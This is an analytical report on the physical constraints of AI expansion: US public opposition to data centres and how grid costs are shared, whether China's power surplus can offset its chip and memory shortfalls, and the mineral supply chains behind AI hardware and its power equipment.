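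Epoch AI says worldwide spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 20 GW. If nearly two-thirds went to the United States, the country would add about 13 GW a year, far above the record of 7.1 GW connected to its grid. Money therefore looks less scarce than grid power for now. If spending had to double every year to keep up with demand, it would reach $4 trillion in two years, and lenders would be much harder to find.

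### Local opposition

A data centre usually needs approval from local officials, and the voters who elect them increasingly oppose data centres. In August 2025 the news site Heatmap found that 42% of Americans opposed a data centre near their home. Nine months later the figure was 71%, according to TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes*. Techstrong IT reports a similar result from a separate poll of 2,244 registered voters, with opposition rising from 52% in December 2025 to 70% in May 2026, and strong opposition from 36% to 58%.

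Electricity bills only partly explain whether people support data centres. Harvard's Salata Institute describes a November 2025 survey that asked 1,000 Americans how a large facility nearby would affect power prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, and whether they would support a data centre, a petrochemical plant, a car factory or a warehouse. About two-thirds expected a data centre to raise electricity prices. But concerns about quality of life mattered twice as much as concerns about electricity prices in explaining their support, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026).

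Prices may matter more now, because most of the shift in opinion came later. In Heatmap's polls, the share of people who blamed data centres for rising electricity costs rose from 28% to 53% over the same nine months.

By late 2025, local officials had delayed or blocked at least 16 data center projects worth $64 billion together, according to a count by the research firm Data Center Watch that Latitude Media cites. The count doesn't separate delays from refusals. At the prices Anthropic's lenders financed, $64 billion would correspond to about 1.4 GW of capacity if it includes chips, or about 6 GW if it covers only the buildings. Officials in Georgia, Illinois, Tennessee, Missouri and Idaho have also adopted or considered moratoriums, which block new projects before developers propose them.

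A developer refused in one county can try another. CSIS expected data centre capacity to more than double in 29 states, and data centres used for training can go almost anywhere with power. Data centres that need to be close to users and internet hubs have fewer choices, and CSIS expected nine states to hold 70% of capacity in 2030. Local refusals will therefore mostly move projects and delay them by months. A statewide ban in Virginia or Texas, which CSIS expected to hold 34% of capacity together, would be far more serious.

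Money can't buy consent as directly as it buys generators. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* reports that companies are interested in using local investments to win consent, and the university's researchers ran an experiment to find out which investments people would want in return.

### Who pays for the grid

A data centre's effect on its neighbours' bills depends on how regulators divide the costs. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) explains that utilities usually spread grid costs over many customers, so any increase a data centre causes isn't limited to its own town. Large consumers often pay under separate price schedules meant to reflect what it costs to serve them, but regulators don't always divide the costs correctly.

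In a study published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University combined records of roughly 4,000 data centres, some built and some only planned, with figures on power demand and grid projects. They covered four large US grids between 2020 and 2025. Annual transmission investment on those grids rose from $2 billion to $34 billion over that period, and data centres caused much of the increase.

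Infrastructure costs linked to data centre growth came to $8.25 billion in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). Data centres paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, and residents paid most of the rest. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reports that lower-income rural households paid a disproportionate share. Feng and You also estimated that data centres raised 2025 wholesale electricity prices by almost 20% in the southern Bay Area and nearly 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth.

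Other researchers have found small effects on household bills. According to Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026), a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania working paper estimates that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised prices by $5.40 per megawatt-hour for industry and $1.70 for households. For an average American home, which uses about 10.6 MWh a year, the increase is about $18 a year. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports on an MIT working paper that puts the rise in residential rates at 2.1%. That would be about $40 a year at July 2026 prices.

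These results can be consistent because they measure different things. Wholesale power is only part of a household's bill, and a price rise around Dallas gets diluted in a national average. A new data centre also buys a lot of electricity, which spreads the fixed cost of existing lines over more sales. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Berkeley Lab study that found lower average retail prices in states where demand had grown. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have some of the highest concentrations of data centres, often had smaller price rises than the country as a whole between 2020 and 2025.

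That may not last once the spare capacity on existing lines is used up. Wholesale prices in PJM's region rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers instead blame PJM's forecasts, because prices rose much less in Texas, which has also added many data centres but relies less on forecasts to set prices. A study in *Environmental Research Letters*, described by Quartz (2026), projects that data centres will raise US wholesale prices by 6–29% by 2030. In Virginia, generation costs could rise by as much as 57%.

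The technology companies could easily afford the whole $5.13 billion that Feng and You found other customers paying, which is about 1.3% of what the largest of these companies invested in 2025. A rule charging data centres for it would barely slow construction and would remove one of the main complaints against them. Residents who object to noise, pollution or the loss of farmland would still have reason to vote against new projects.

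## Working out what China's electricity surplus is worth in compute

Cheap, plentiful power could make up for weak chips, because a data centre can run more of them to do the same work. Elon Musk predicted in January 2026 that companies would soon make "more chips than we can turn on" everywhere except in China (Energy Connects, *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*, 2026). The same month, Samantha Dart, a commodities analyst at Goldman Sachs, warned that the United States might lose its lead in AI because of power shortages (Carrier Management, 2026). To make up for weak chips with power, China needs spare firm capacity where data centres can use it, and enough chips to put there.

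### The size of the surplus

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, equal to 42% of total US capacity. BloombergNEF expects China to add more than 3,400 GW over the next five years, almost six times the expected US additions. These are nameplate figures, and much of the new capacity is solar and wind.

The table converts a year like 2025 to firm capacity, using the PJM credits that CSIS applied to US plants. The split between sources is an assumption chosen to show the method.

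| Source | Nameplate | Credit | Firm capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 300 GW | 13% | 39 GW |
| Wind | 120 GW | 34% | 41 GW |
| Coal and other steady plants | 123 GW | 84% | 103 GW |
| Total | 543 GW | 34% | 183 GW |

China's weather and peak hours differ from PJM's, so the total is rough. With NERC's summer credits, which favour solar, it would be 307 GW. On either figure, China adds more firm capacity in a year than PJM's entire region needs.

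Most of China's surplus electricity will go to customers other than data centres. The research firm Bernstein forecasts that China will use 13,500 TWh of electricity in 2030, and notes that demand has grown faster than the economy in each of the past five years, according to The Daily Star. BloombergNEF expects data centres to account for 6% of the growth in Chinese demand between 2024 and 2030, compared with 38% in the United States.

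Goldman Sachs's estimate of spare capacity is more useful than the figure for additions because it allows for this growth. The bank expects China to have about 400 GW to spare by 2030 (Murtaugh, 2025, *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*), over three times the 122 GW of data centre capacity it expects worldwide by then.

Some of the 400 GW may be the reserve that every grid has to keep. Grids typically aim for a reserve of at least 15% of peak demand. Bernstein's 13,500 TWh a year is an average of 1,541 GW, and the peak must be higher, so a 15% reserve would take at least 231 GW. If Goldman's figure includes that reserve, no more than 169 GW is available for new customers. 169 GW would still be enough for all the world's data centres.

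China's own data centres will need far less. They had 32 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and announced projects will add 28 GW by 2030, according to *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, by Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues. They would then use 289 TWh a year, about 2.3% of the country's electricity. Wood Mackenzie, another research firm, forecasts 479 TWh, which is still only 3.5% of Bernstein's national total.

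### Western power and eastern users

The national surplus doesn't help a data centre in Shanghai if the spare power is in Inner Mongolia. Most Chinese data centres are still in and around eastern cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies told Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US?* that these places have difficulty supplying power and have restricted new data centres. His account suggests that grid connection is an issue in the biggest cities, although David Fishman, a consultant in Shanghai, has called it "a non-issue in China", which may well be true of the country as a whole.

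Western China often has too much power at the wrong time. When local customers can't use all the output of wind and solar farms and the transmission lines out of the region are full, grid operators order the farms to produce less, which is called curtailment. Curtailed energy is nearly free but comes in bursts. Suppose a grid curtails 10% of the output of 1 GW of solar panels that average a quarter of their rated power. The lost energy is about 0.22 TWh a year, mostly around midday. A 1 GW data centre at 80% load uses 7 TWh a year, day and night, so it would need the curtailed output of about 32 GW of panels, plus batteries or other power plants to cover the remaining hours.

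ICDS's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025) describes "East Data, West Computing", a programme the Chinese government launched in February 2022 to process data from the east in western regions with plentiful renewable energy and cooler weather. China also sends power east over ultra-high-voltage lines, some of which run at 1,000 kV and lose about a quarter as much energy as a comparable 500 kV line. Moving data is easier, since fibre-optic cable is much cheaper than a power line. But distance slows replies to users, so the west is better suited to training AI models.

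Beijing's energy plan for 2026–2030, released in June 2026, treats computing as electricity demand to plan for, whereas the previous plan treated data centres as infrastructure to build efficiently (Ma, 2026, *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*). The new plan introduces "green direct connection", which links data centres to clean power. The largest clusters are already in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, with more reported in Qinghai and Xinjiang, and all four regions have high curtailment. Ma concludes that Beijing wants data centres to absorb surplus solar and wind power while other countries are objecting to China's clean energy exports.

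The programme has also produced waste. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes local governments competing for projects, developers building on speculation, and many data centres standing idle. An idle data centre in Ningxia may have power but lack suitable chips, or have chips that nobody wants to rent, and another power plant would solve neither problem.

### What cheap power saves

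Industrial electricity costs about 30% less in China than in the United States, according to Bank of America figures in The Daily Star. For a 400 MW data centre running at 80% load, a 30% discount on the American grid price of $90–95 per megawatt-hour saves about $78 million a year, or $390 million over five years. The saving on construction is larger, since building such a site, without the computing hardware, costs $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*

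These savings total about $2 billion. The chips for 400 MW would cost $14 billion at the price Anthropic's lenders financed, so the Chinese developer would break even if its chips cost about 14% more for the same amount of computing.

The actual difference is much larger for raw calculations. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, assuming prices of $40,000 and $20,000 respectively. But at those prices, the two chips move data to and from memory at the same speed per dollar. Generating text often depends more on memory speed than on calculations, so cheap power and buildings could give China a cost advantage in generating text.

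Some local governments have also offered cheaper power to data centres that use Chinese chips. Halving the bill in the example above would save about another $90 million a year, which over five years would equal 3% of the cost of the chips. A subsidy of that size could decide the choice between two similar chips, but it would not make up for a chip that does a third of the work per dollar.

### Huawei and Nvidia per unit of power

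Chip speeds are only comparable at the same precision, which is the number of bits used to store each number. FP4 uses 4 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP16 uses 16. Fewer bits make calculations faster but less exact. The B300 is almost three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8, so comparing its FP4 speed with another chip's FP8 speed would greatly exaggerate its lead.

The first three rows below are peak specifications from Epoch AI, except the B300's FP8 figure, which is calculated from its rating of about 2.5 H100-equivalents. The other rows are estimates from Cunningham (2026), *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, for the GB300, which pairs B300 chips with an Nvidia processor. One PFLOPS is a million billion calculations a second.

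| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed | 2 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 6.75 times |
| FP8 speed | 1 PFLOPS | About 5 PFLOPS | 5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2 times |
| Text generation | – | – | 2.9–3.3 times |
| Training | – | – | 8–10 times |
| Energy per token | – | – | About equal |

Training widens the gap because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and delays and failures leave many of them waiting. Huawei's software is also less mature. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

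The last row is surprising and may be too favourable to Huawei. Epoch AI's projection for a new building in Inner Mongolia implies about 1.8 kW of computing equipment for each 950DT, about the same as for each GPU in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. If both figures are right, a 950DT that generates a third as much text as the Nvidia GPU uses about three times as much energy per token. Huawei did not plan to ship the 950DT until the last quarter of 2026, so both estimates come from models rather than measurements.

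The evidence is better for the previous generation. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, each with about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, according to SemiAnalysis. In total, the system does about 1.8 times as many calculations as Nvidia's rack. By Cunningham's figures, it draws about 550 kW and the rack roughly 120 kW, so Huawei's system uses about 2.6 times as much power per calculation.

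China has enough electricity to accept that penalty. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete the main training run for a model like Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146. At 2.5 kW per chip including overhead, the run would use 147 GWh, costing about $9 million at the Chinese price assumed above. The chips would cost $1 billion. The same number of GB300s could theoretically finish in about five days, so the delay is a much bigger loss to the developer than the extra electricity.

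The gap in performance per watt will probably widen. Nvidia has already shipped its next system, Vera Rubin, and claims it has 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt.

### Counting the chips

The number of chips China can get sets an upper limit on how much power they can use. Suppose Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million domestic accelerators in 2025. This is a generous count, since Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 for Huawei and Cunningham's partial figures for Cambricon, Iluvatar and Biren add up to only about one million. If each chip draws no more than 1 kW and the overhead is 2.5, then

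1.65 million × 1 kW × 2.5 = 4.1 GW

All the accelerators China made in 2025 would need about 2% of the firm capacity in the example for that year, and less than the 7.1 GW that the United States connected to its grid in its best year. Even a grid that connects data centres as slowly as the American one could have powered them, so China was short of chips rather than power in 2025.

New and planned data centres support the same conclusion. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, has finished and partly switched on a 1 GW site that uses only domestic chips, Tom's Hardware reported in August. Filling it would take about 400,000 chips at 2.5 kW each, half of what Huawei produced in 2025. DeepSeek is planning a site of similar size at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data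 centre*. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs there (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026)). Those would use about 0.4 GW.

Chinese companies spend less on AI infrastructure than American ones, but demand for Huawei's chips suggests that this is not why China has fewer AI data centres. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest US cloud companies outspent the four biggest Chinese ones by about eight to one, and suggests that Chinese companies rely partly on state-backed data centres. Low spending would leave Huawei with unsold chips, but the company has shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

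### The Horinger study

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate how much heat the site's cooling equipment could remove, and from that roughly how much computing equipment each building could hold.

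The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings. One zone has few cooling towers, so the researchers judged that it probably had no powerful AI chips and left it out. The other two zones had four finished buildings with room for 286 MW of computing equipment. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour above a tower suggested that three of the buildings were running, and the researchers expected the fourth to open by December.

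The images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred the models from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimated that Horinger was running about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together worth 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre by that measure, and the top of the interval is about 12%.

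Horinger's computing equipment uses 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), and provides about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Colossus 2 provides about 1,200 per megawatt, and its computing equipment uses 946 MW. To match Colossus 2, Huawei would need computing equipment that uses about 2.4 GW, which China could easily supply. Huawei would also need about 1.5 million 910Cs, but it had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

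The site also provides a check on the 4.1 GW limit. Its 170 MW works out to 1.5 kW of computing equipment per chip, or 2.1 kW with Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling. This is a little below the 2.5 kW assumed above.

Epoch AI also assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the rate reported for the surrounding development zone. That rate is weak evidence of a chip shortage, because it also covers other companies' data centres, some of which may lack customers rather than chips.

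Horinger is unlikely to catch up soon. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, after Huawei opens a building with newer chips. Of the other Chinese sites the researchers reviewed, only one in Ulanqab and Huawei's own in Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The researchers searched only major hubs, so they could have missed a larger site.

### Memory and chip production

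Huawei can't make many more chips without more high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before US export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators this year, nearly twice as many as in 2025, but only about 240,000 of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

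| Chips Huawei makes in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 Ascend 950PRs | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 Ascend 910Cs | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory |
| 240,000 Ascend 950DTs | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 Ascend 950DTs | Smuggled foreign memory |

These figures are medians from a model, and the smuggling estimate is especially speculative. Epoch AI derived it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors.

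Half of the chips therefore do not use high-bandwidth memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the prompt. This stage takes many calculations but moves relatively little data, so slow memory delays it less than it delays writing the answer.

All 1.5 million chips are worth about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce. Chinese memory output should grow quickly. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 and should reach 100,000 in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI used. But without foreign memory, Huawei would still make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, because its current output depends heavily on the stockpile and on slower memory.

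Making the processors is difficult too. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the one Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei can compensate with more silicon, but large dies (single pieces of silicon) are more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly and 70% of 137 mm² dies work, the share of working dies with an area of A mm² is

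yield = 0.70^(A ÷ 137)

The formula gives a yield of 12% for an 800 mm² die. Huawei's 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, and its 950 has two of about 400 mm² each. By the same formula, the smaller size raises the yield from 18% to 35%. Huawei gets more working chips from each wafer but gives up some performance per chip. SMIC's actual defect rate may differ from the one assumed here, but Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei moved to smaller dies.

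### Nvidia's sales to China

Imported chips could let China use its surplus sooner, but Nvidia has stopped supplying them. The United States eased its rules in January 2026 so that Nvidia could apply for licences to sell the H200, a more powerful chip than Huawei's. The US government collected a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). That was about 2% of its revenue.

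On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US government had issued new export rules the day before.

The lost supply is large by Chinese standards. If an H200 costs $30,000, one quarter's spending of $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 of them. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips would provide as much compute as the whole Horinger site. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. At 0.7 kW each plus the usual overhead, those three million chips would need only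 5.3 GW.

### When the surplus would begin to matter

The surplus gives China an advantage in compute once China obtains more chips each year than a slower grid could connect. If that slower grid could connect 7.1 GW a year, the US record, the threshold would be about 2.8 million accelerators a year at 2.5 kW each. The threshold is lower for newer chips that draw more power.

China probably won't get there by 2028 without large imports or much more smuggling. The million H100-equivalents that Huawei could make that year with Chinese memory would need about 3 GW, including cooling, at Horinger's rate, or about 5 GW at the lower rate Epoch AI projects for Horinger's next building. Other Chinese chip makers would add to this, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

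The surplus could matter a great deal by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China expands its production of high-bandwidth memory 18-fold from the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents in a year. At Horinger's rate, those chips would need 35–53 GW. Newer chips should use less, but even half that much power would be more than twice the US record. That demand would fit within the 169 GW that China would have left after keeping a 15% reserve.

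The extra power would be most useful at that stage, because Huawei would be less short of memory. It could then make up for some of the weakness of each chip by building more of them, and China would have the electricity to run them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times.

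## Tracing the minerals in AI hardware and its power supply

China lacks advanced chips, but the companies that make those chips and the equipment that powers them depend on Chinese refineries for some of their materials. An analyst can judge any one dependence by starting with a part and finding out what material it needs, which processing step produces that material, which countries carry out the step, and what could replace it.

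Makers of the machines that etch circuits into silicon wafers coat the inside of the chambers with yttrium oxide, which separation plants have to produce from mixed rare earths. According to *Yttrium*, a US Geological Survey summary (Johnston, 2026), China supplied 70% of US yttrium imports from 2021 to 2024, Germany 11% and Austria 8%. But nearly all of the imported yttrium came from concentrate processed in China, so switching to a German supplier would not end US dependence on China. Johnston adds that in most electronic uses no other element can directly replace yttrium.

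The glass core of optical fibre contains germanium, and China is the largest producer of germanium. But fibre makers can get at least some of their germanium without relying on any Chinese plant. According to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026), a mine in Alaska produces zinc concentrate containing germanium, a refinery in Canada recovers the germanium, and a company in Oklahoma turns imported and recycled germanium into the compound that fibre makers use.

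### What China mines and what it refines

The table uses the newest national figures in USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) and the IEA's shares for graphite and the four magnet rare earths: neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium.

| Material | Use in AI computing | China's share of mining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rare earths | Magnets, coatings, polishing | 69% (2025) | No single figure |
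| Magnet rare earths | Motors in drives, fans and chipmaking tools | 60% (2024) | 91% (2024) |
| Yttrium | Etching chambers, gas turbines | Most (2025) | Nearly all of what the US imports |
| Gallium | Power electronics | By-product of aluminium | 99% (2025) |
| Germanium | Optical fibre | By-product of zinc and coal | Largest producer, share uncertain |
| Indium | Lasers and light detectors | By-product of zinc | About 70% (2025) |
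| Graphite | Batteries | Largest producer | Over 90% |
| Copper | Cables, transformers, chip wiring | 8% (2025) | 48% (2025) |

China produces 94% of the main type of rare earth magnet, compared with 91% of refined rare earths. Its share of refining may have fallen slightly since 2024. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) found that new projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia had modestly reduced the concentration of rare earth refining, while refining of most other minerals had become more concentrated.

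China's share of world refining doesn't by itself show how much the United States depends on China. China refines nearly half the world's copper, but Chile supplied 68% of US refined copper imports from 2021 to 2024 and Canada supplied 16% (Flanagan, 2026, *Copper*). For gallium, China's small share of direct US supply may understate US dependence. China supplied only 18% of US gallium metal, while Canada was the largest source, with 28%. But USGS lists no primary production in Canada, so Canadian suppliers must have started with imported metal or scrap.

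The IEA ranks materials by how concentrated their supply is, whether users have alternatives and how important the uses are. The eight it considers most exposed include magnet rare earths, yttrium, gallium, germanium and graphite, but not copper or indium.

### Light and heavy rare earths

Johnston (2026) explains in *Rare Earths (Heavy)* that the USGS counts yttrium and the seven elements from terbium to lutetium as heavy rare earths. The IEA describes all seven elements that China put under export licensing in April 2025 as heavy, but only four of them (terbium, dysprosium, lutetium and yttrium) are on the USGS list.

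Light and heavy rare earths mostly come from different ores. The big mines at Mountain Pass in California and Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia extract bastnaesite, a hard-rock mineral rich in light rare earths. Clays in Myanmar are the largest source of heavy rare earths, according to *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI.

Neodymium makes up 12% of the rare earths in average bastnaesite, but dysprosium makes up only 0.03%. *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the United States mined bastnaesite concentrate containing 51,000 tonnes of rare earth oxides in 2025. At the average share, that concentrate would contain about 15 tonnes of dysprosium. Yttrium makes up about 0.12% of the rare earths at Mountain Pass, or about 60 tonnes, while the country consumed about 300 tonnes. A new separation plant at the mine could supply plenty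 of neodymium but would need ore from elsewhere to make much dysprosium or yttrium.

### What only the chip factory needs

Rare earths matter more to the machines that make accelerators than to the chips themselves. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns, and ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon, contain powerful magnets. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese policy, explains that adding dysprosium keeps these magnets strong when they get hot. Some other tools use samarium-cobalt magnets.

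Etching machines use a plasma, or electrically charged gas, that often contains fluorine. Fluorine plasma eats into the chamber walls as well as the wafer. Yttrium oxide and yttrium fluoride resist it, so they protect the chamber and make it last longer.

Industrial lasers often use crystals of yttrium aluminium garnet, and chip factories use such lasers for jobs like marking and cutting wafers. The lithography machines that print the circuits use other light sources. Many use an argon fluoride gas laser, and the most advanced fire a carbon dioxide laser at droplets of tin to produce their light. A shortage of yttrium crystals would therefore affect supporting equipment more than the light sources for lithography.

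Cerium is much easier to obtain. Chip factories polish each wafer flat before adding another layer of circuitry, pressing it against a rotating pad wet with slurry. For some layers the slurry contains cerium oxide, which reacts with the silicon dioxide on the surface and helps wear it away. Cerium makes up about half the rare earths in bastnaesite, more than refiners can easily sell, and the oxide cost only $1.71 a kilogram in 2025. The main difficulty in replacing Chinese cerium would be making particles fine and uniform enough not to scratch a wafer.

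The more often a chip factory needs new supplies of a material, the sooner a shortage would affect production. The factory uses up slurry every day and has to renew worn chamber coatings regularly. Magnets and lasers last for years, so losing their supply would delay new machines and repairs while existing machines kept running.

Some materials that factories need, such as helium, have little to do with China. Fighting in the Middle East disrupted production in Qatar, the world's largest helium exporter, and the IEA reported that this affected chip manufacturing.

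### What goes into the accelerator and its board

A GPU contains at least 20 minerals, according to Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap*. The chip is mostly silicon, with copper wiring and, in many designs, tungsten contacts that join the wiring to the transistors. IEA (2026) found that tungsten prices rose sixfold between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Some chip factories also use germane, a gas made from germanium, to grow thin silicon-germanium layers in the transistors.

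The circuit board around the chip carries many ceramic capacitors, which smooth the voltage. Manufacturers often add traces of the rare earths dysprosium or yttrium to the ceramic so that it lasts longer. The amounts are tiny, but the capacitor maker needs them for every batch, so losing the supply would stop production once stocks ran out. A lithography machine already in the factory would keep working without new rare-earth magnets.

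### Drives, power electronics and optical links

Hard drives hold much of the data that AI companies keep for training. The motor that swings a drive's reading arm uses neodymium magnets, as do some cooling fans. Drives and fans run fairly cool, so their magnets need little or no dysprosium, and their supply depends mainly on China's magnet factories. A data centre could switch to solid-state drives, which have no magnets but cost more for the same storage. Fans can use weaker magnets made from iron oxide, and liquid-cooled racks need fewer fans.

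Gallium goes into the electronics that convert power for the chips. Transistors made of gallium nitride can switch current on and off faster than silicon ones and waste less energy, so the converter can be smaller. Small size matters because the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects another fourfold rise by 2027. Silicon and silicon carbide transistors can do the same job in many converters, but the converters are then larger or less efficient.

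Data centre growth to 2030 would need gallium equal to 11% of 2024 world demand, compared with 3% for rare earths and 2% for copper, according to an IEA forecast cited in The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*. USGS has since raised its estimate of 2024 gallium production from 760 to 848 tonnes. If demand was about equal to production, 11% is 93 tonnes. At the 2025 US import price of $580 a kilogram, this would cost $54 million, about 0.01% of what the largest technology companies invested that year. Data centre operators could easily outbid other buyers if gallium were available from suppliers outside China.

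Optical links carry data between racks as pulses of light. Many of their lasers and detectors are made of indium phosphide, which can emit and detect light at wavelengths that pass easily through glass fibre. China refined 760 of the world's 1,100 tonnes of indium in 2025 (Crangle, 2026, *Indium*). The remaining 340 tonnes exceed the 220 tonnes that the United States uses, but other countries need indium too. Most indium goes into the transparent coatings on screens, so laser makers could outbid screen makers for some of it.

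China's export restrictions in February 2025 partly tested the supply of indium. China's shipments of unworked metal fell 72% in the year to September, but the US price rose only from $383 a kilogram at the start of 2025 to a peak of $408. The metal so far looks less likely to run short than indium phosphide wafers, which are much harder to make.

Optical fibre needs germanium to keep light inside its core. According to USGS, adding germanium dioxide raises the core's refractive index, which determines how much the glass bends light. Light that strikes the boundary with the outer glass at a shallow angle then reflects back into the core.

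US imports of germanium metal fell by 67% in 2025 after a Chinese export ban, while imports of germanium dioxide rose by 55%, mostly from countries other than China. Optical fibre makers use the dioxide and a chloride made from it, so the ban did more harm to companies that need the metal for infrared lenses and satellite solar cells. But average prices of both the metal and the dioxide roughly doubled.

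### Turbines and batteries

The gas in a modern turbine is hotter than the melting point of its metal blades. Cooling air flows through the blades, and a thin ceramic coating insulates them. The coating is usually zirconium oxide. Pure zirconium oxide cracks because its crystal structure changes as it heats and cools, but adding a few percent of yttrium oxide prevents this. Calcium or magnesium oxide can also prevent it, but Johnston notes that the resulting ceramics are generally less tough.

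The yttrium itself costs little. At the average 2025 price of $9 a kilogram, the 300 tonnes the United States consumed would have cost about $2.7 million. But the country has no fully commercial plant to separate or refine yttrium, and a turbine maker can't sell a blade without its yttrium-containing coating.

Batteries at data centres depend on graphite, the usual material for the negative electrode. The United States imports all its natural graphite, according to E&E News' *US increasingly dependent on importing critical minerals*. Factories can also make graphite from petroleum coke, but China leads production of that kind too.

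Data centres account for a small share of demand in this market. Assuming four hours of storage, the 20–25 GW of batteries that the IEA expects them to have by 2030 would hold at most 100 GWh, about 7% of the world's battery demand in 2025 alone. Operators would therefore compete for supply mainly with car makers and power companies. Data centres that need only a few minutes of backup could go back to lead-acid batteries, which contain no graphite electrodes but are heavier and wear out sooner.

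### Transformers, steel and copper

A transformer has copper or aluminium windings around a core made of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, which is iron with about 3% silicon. Mills roll and heat the steel until its crystals line up, which reduces the energy lost each time the current reverses direction. Iron and silicon are plentiful, so opening a mine would not relieve a shortage of this steel. Few mills can make it, and the United States has only one producer, Cleveland-Cliffs.

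Copper accounts for 10–15% of the price of transformers and power cables, according to the IEA, so a 50% rise in the copper price would make them only 5–8% more expensive. The United States mines about a million tonnes of copper a year but exports a third of it as ore and concentrate, partly because it has just two active smelters, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Protecting existing US and allied copper smelting capacity*.

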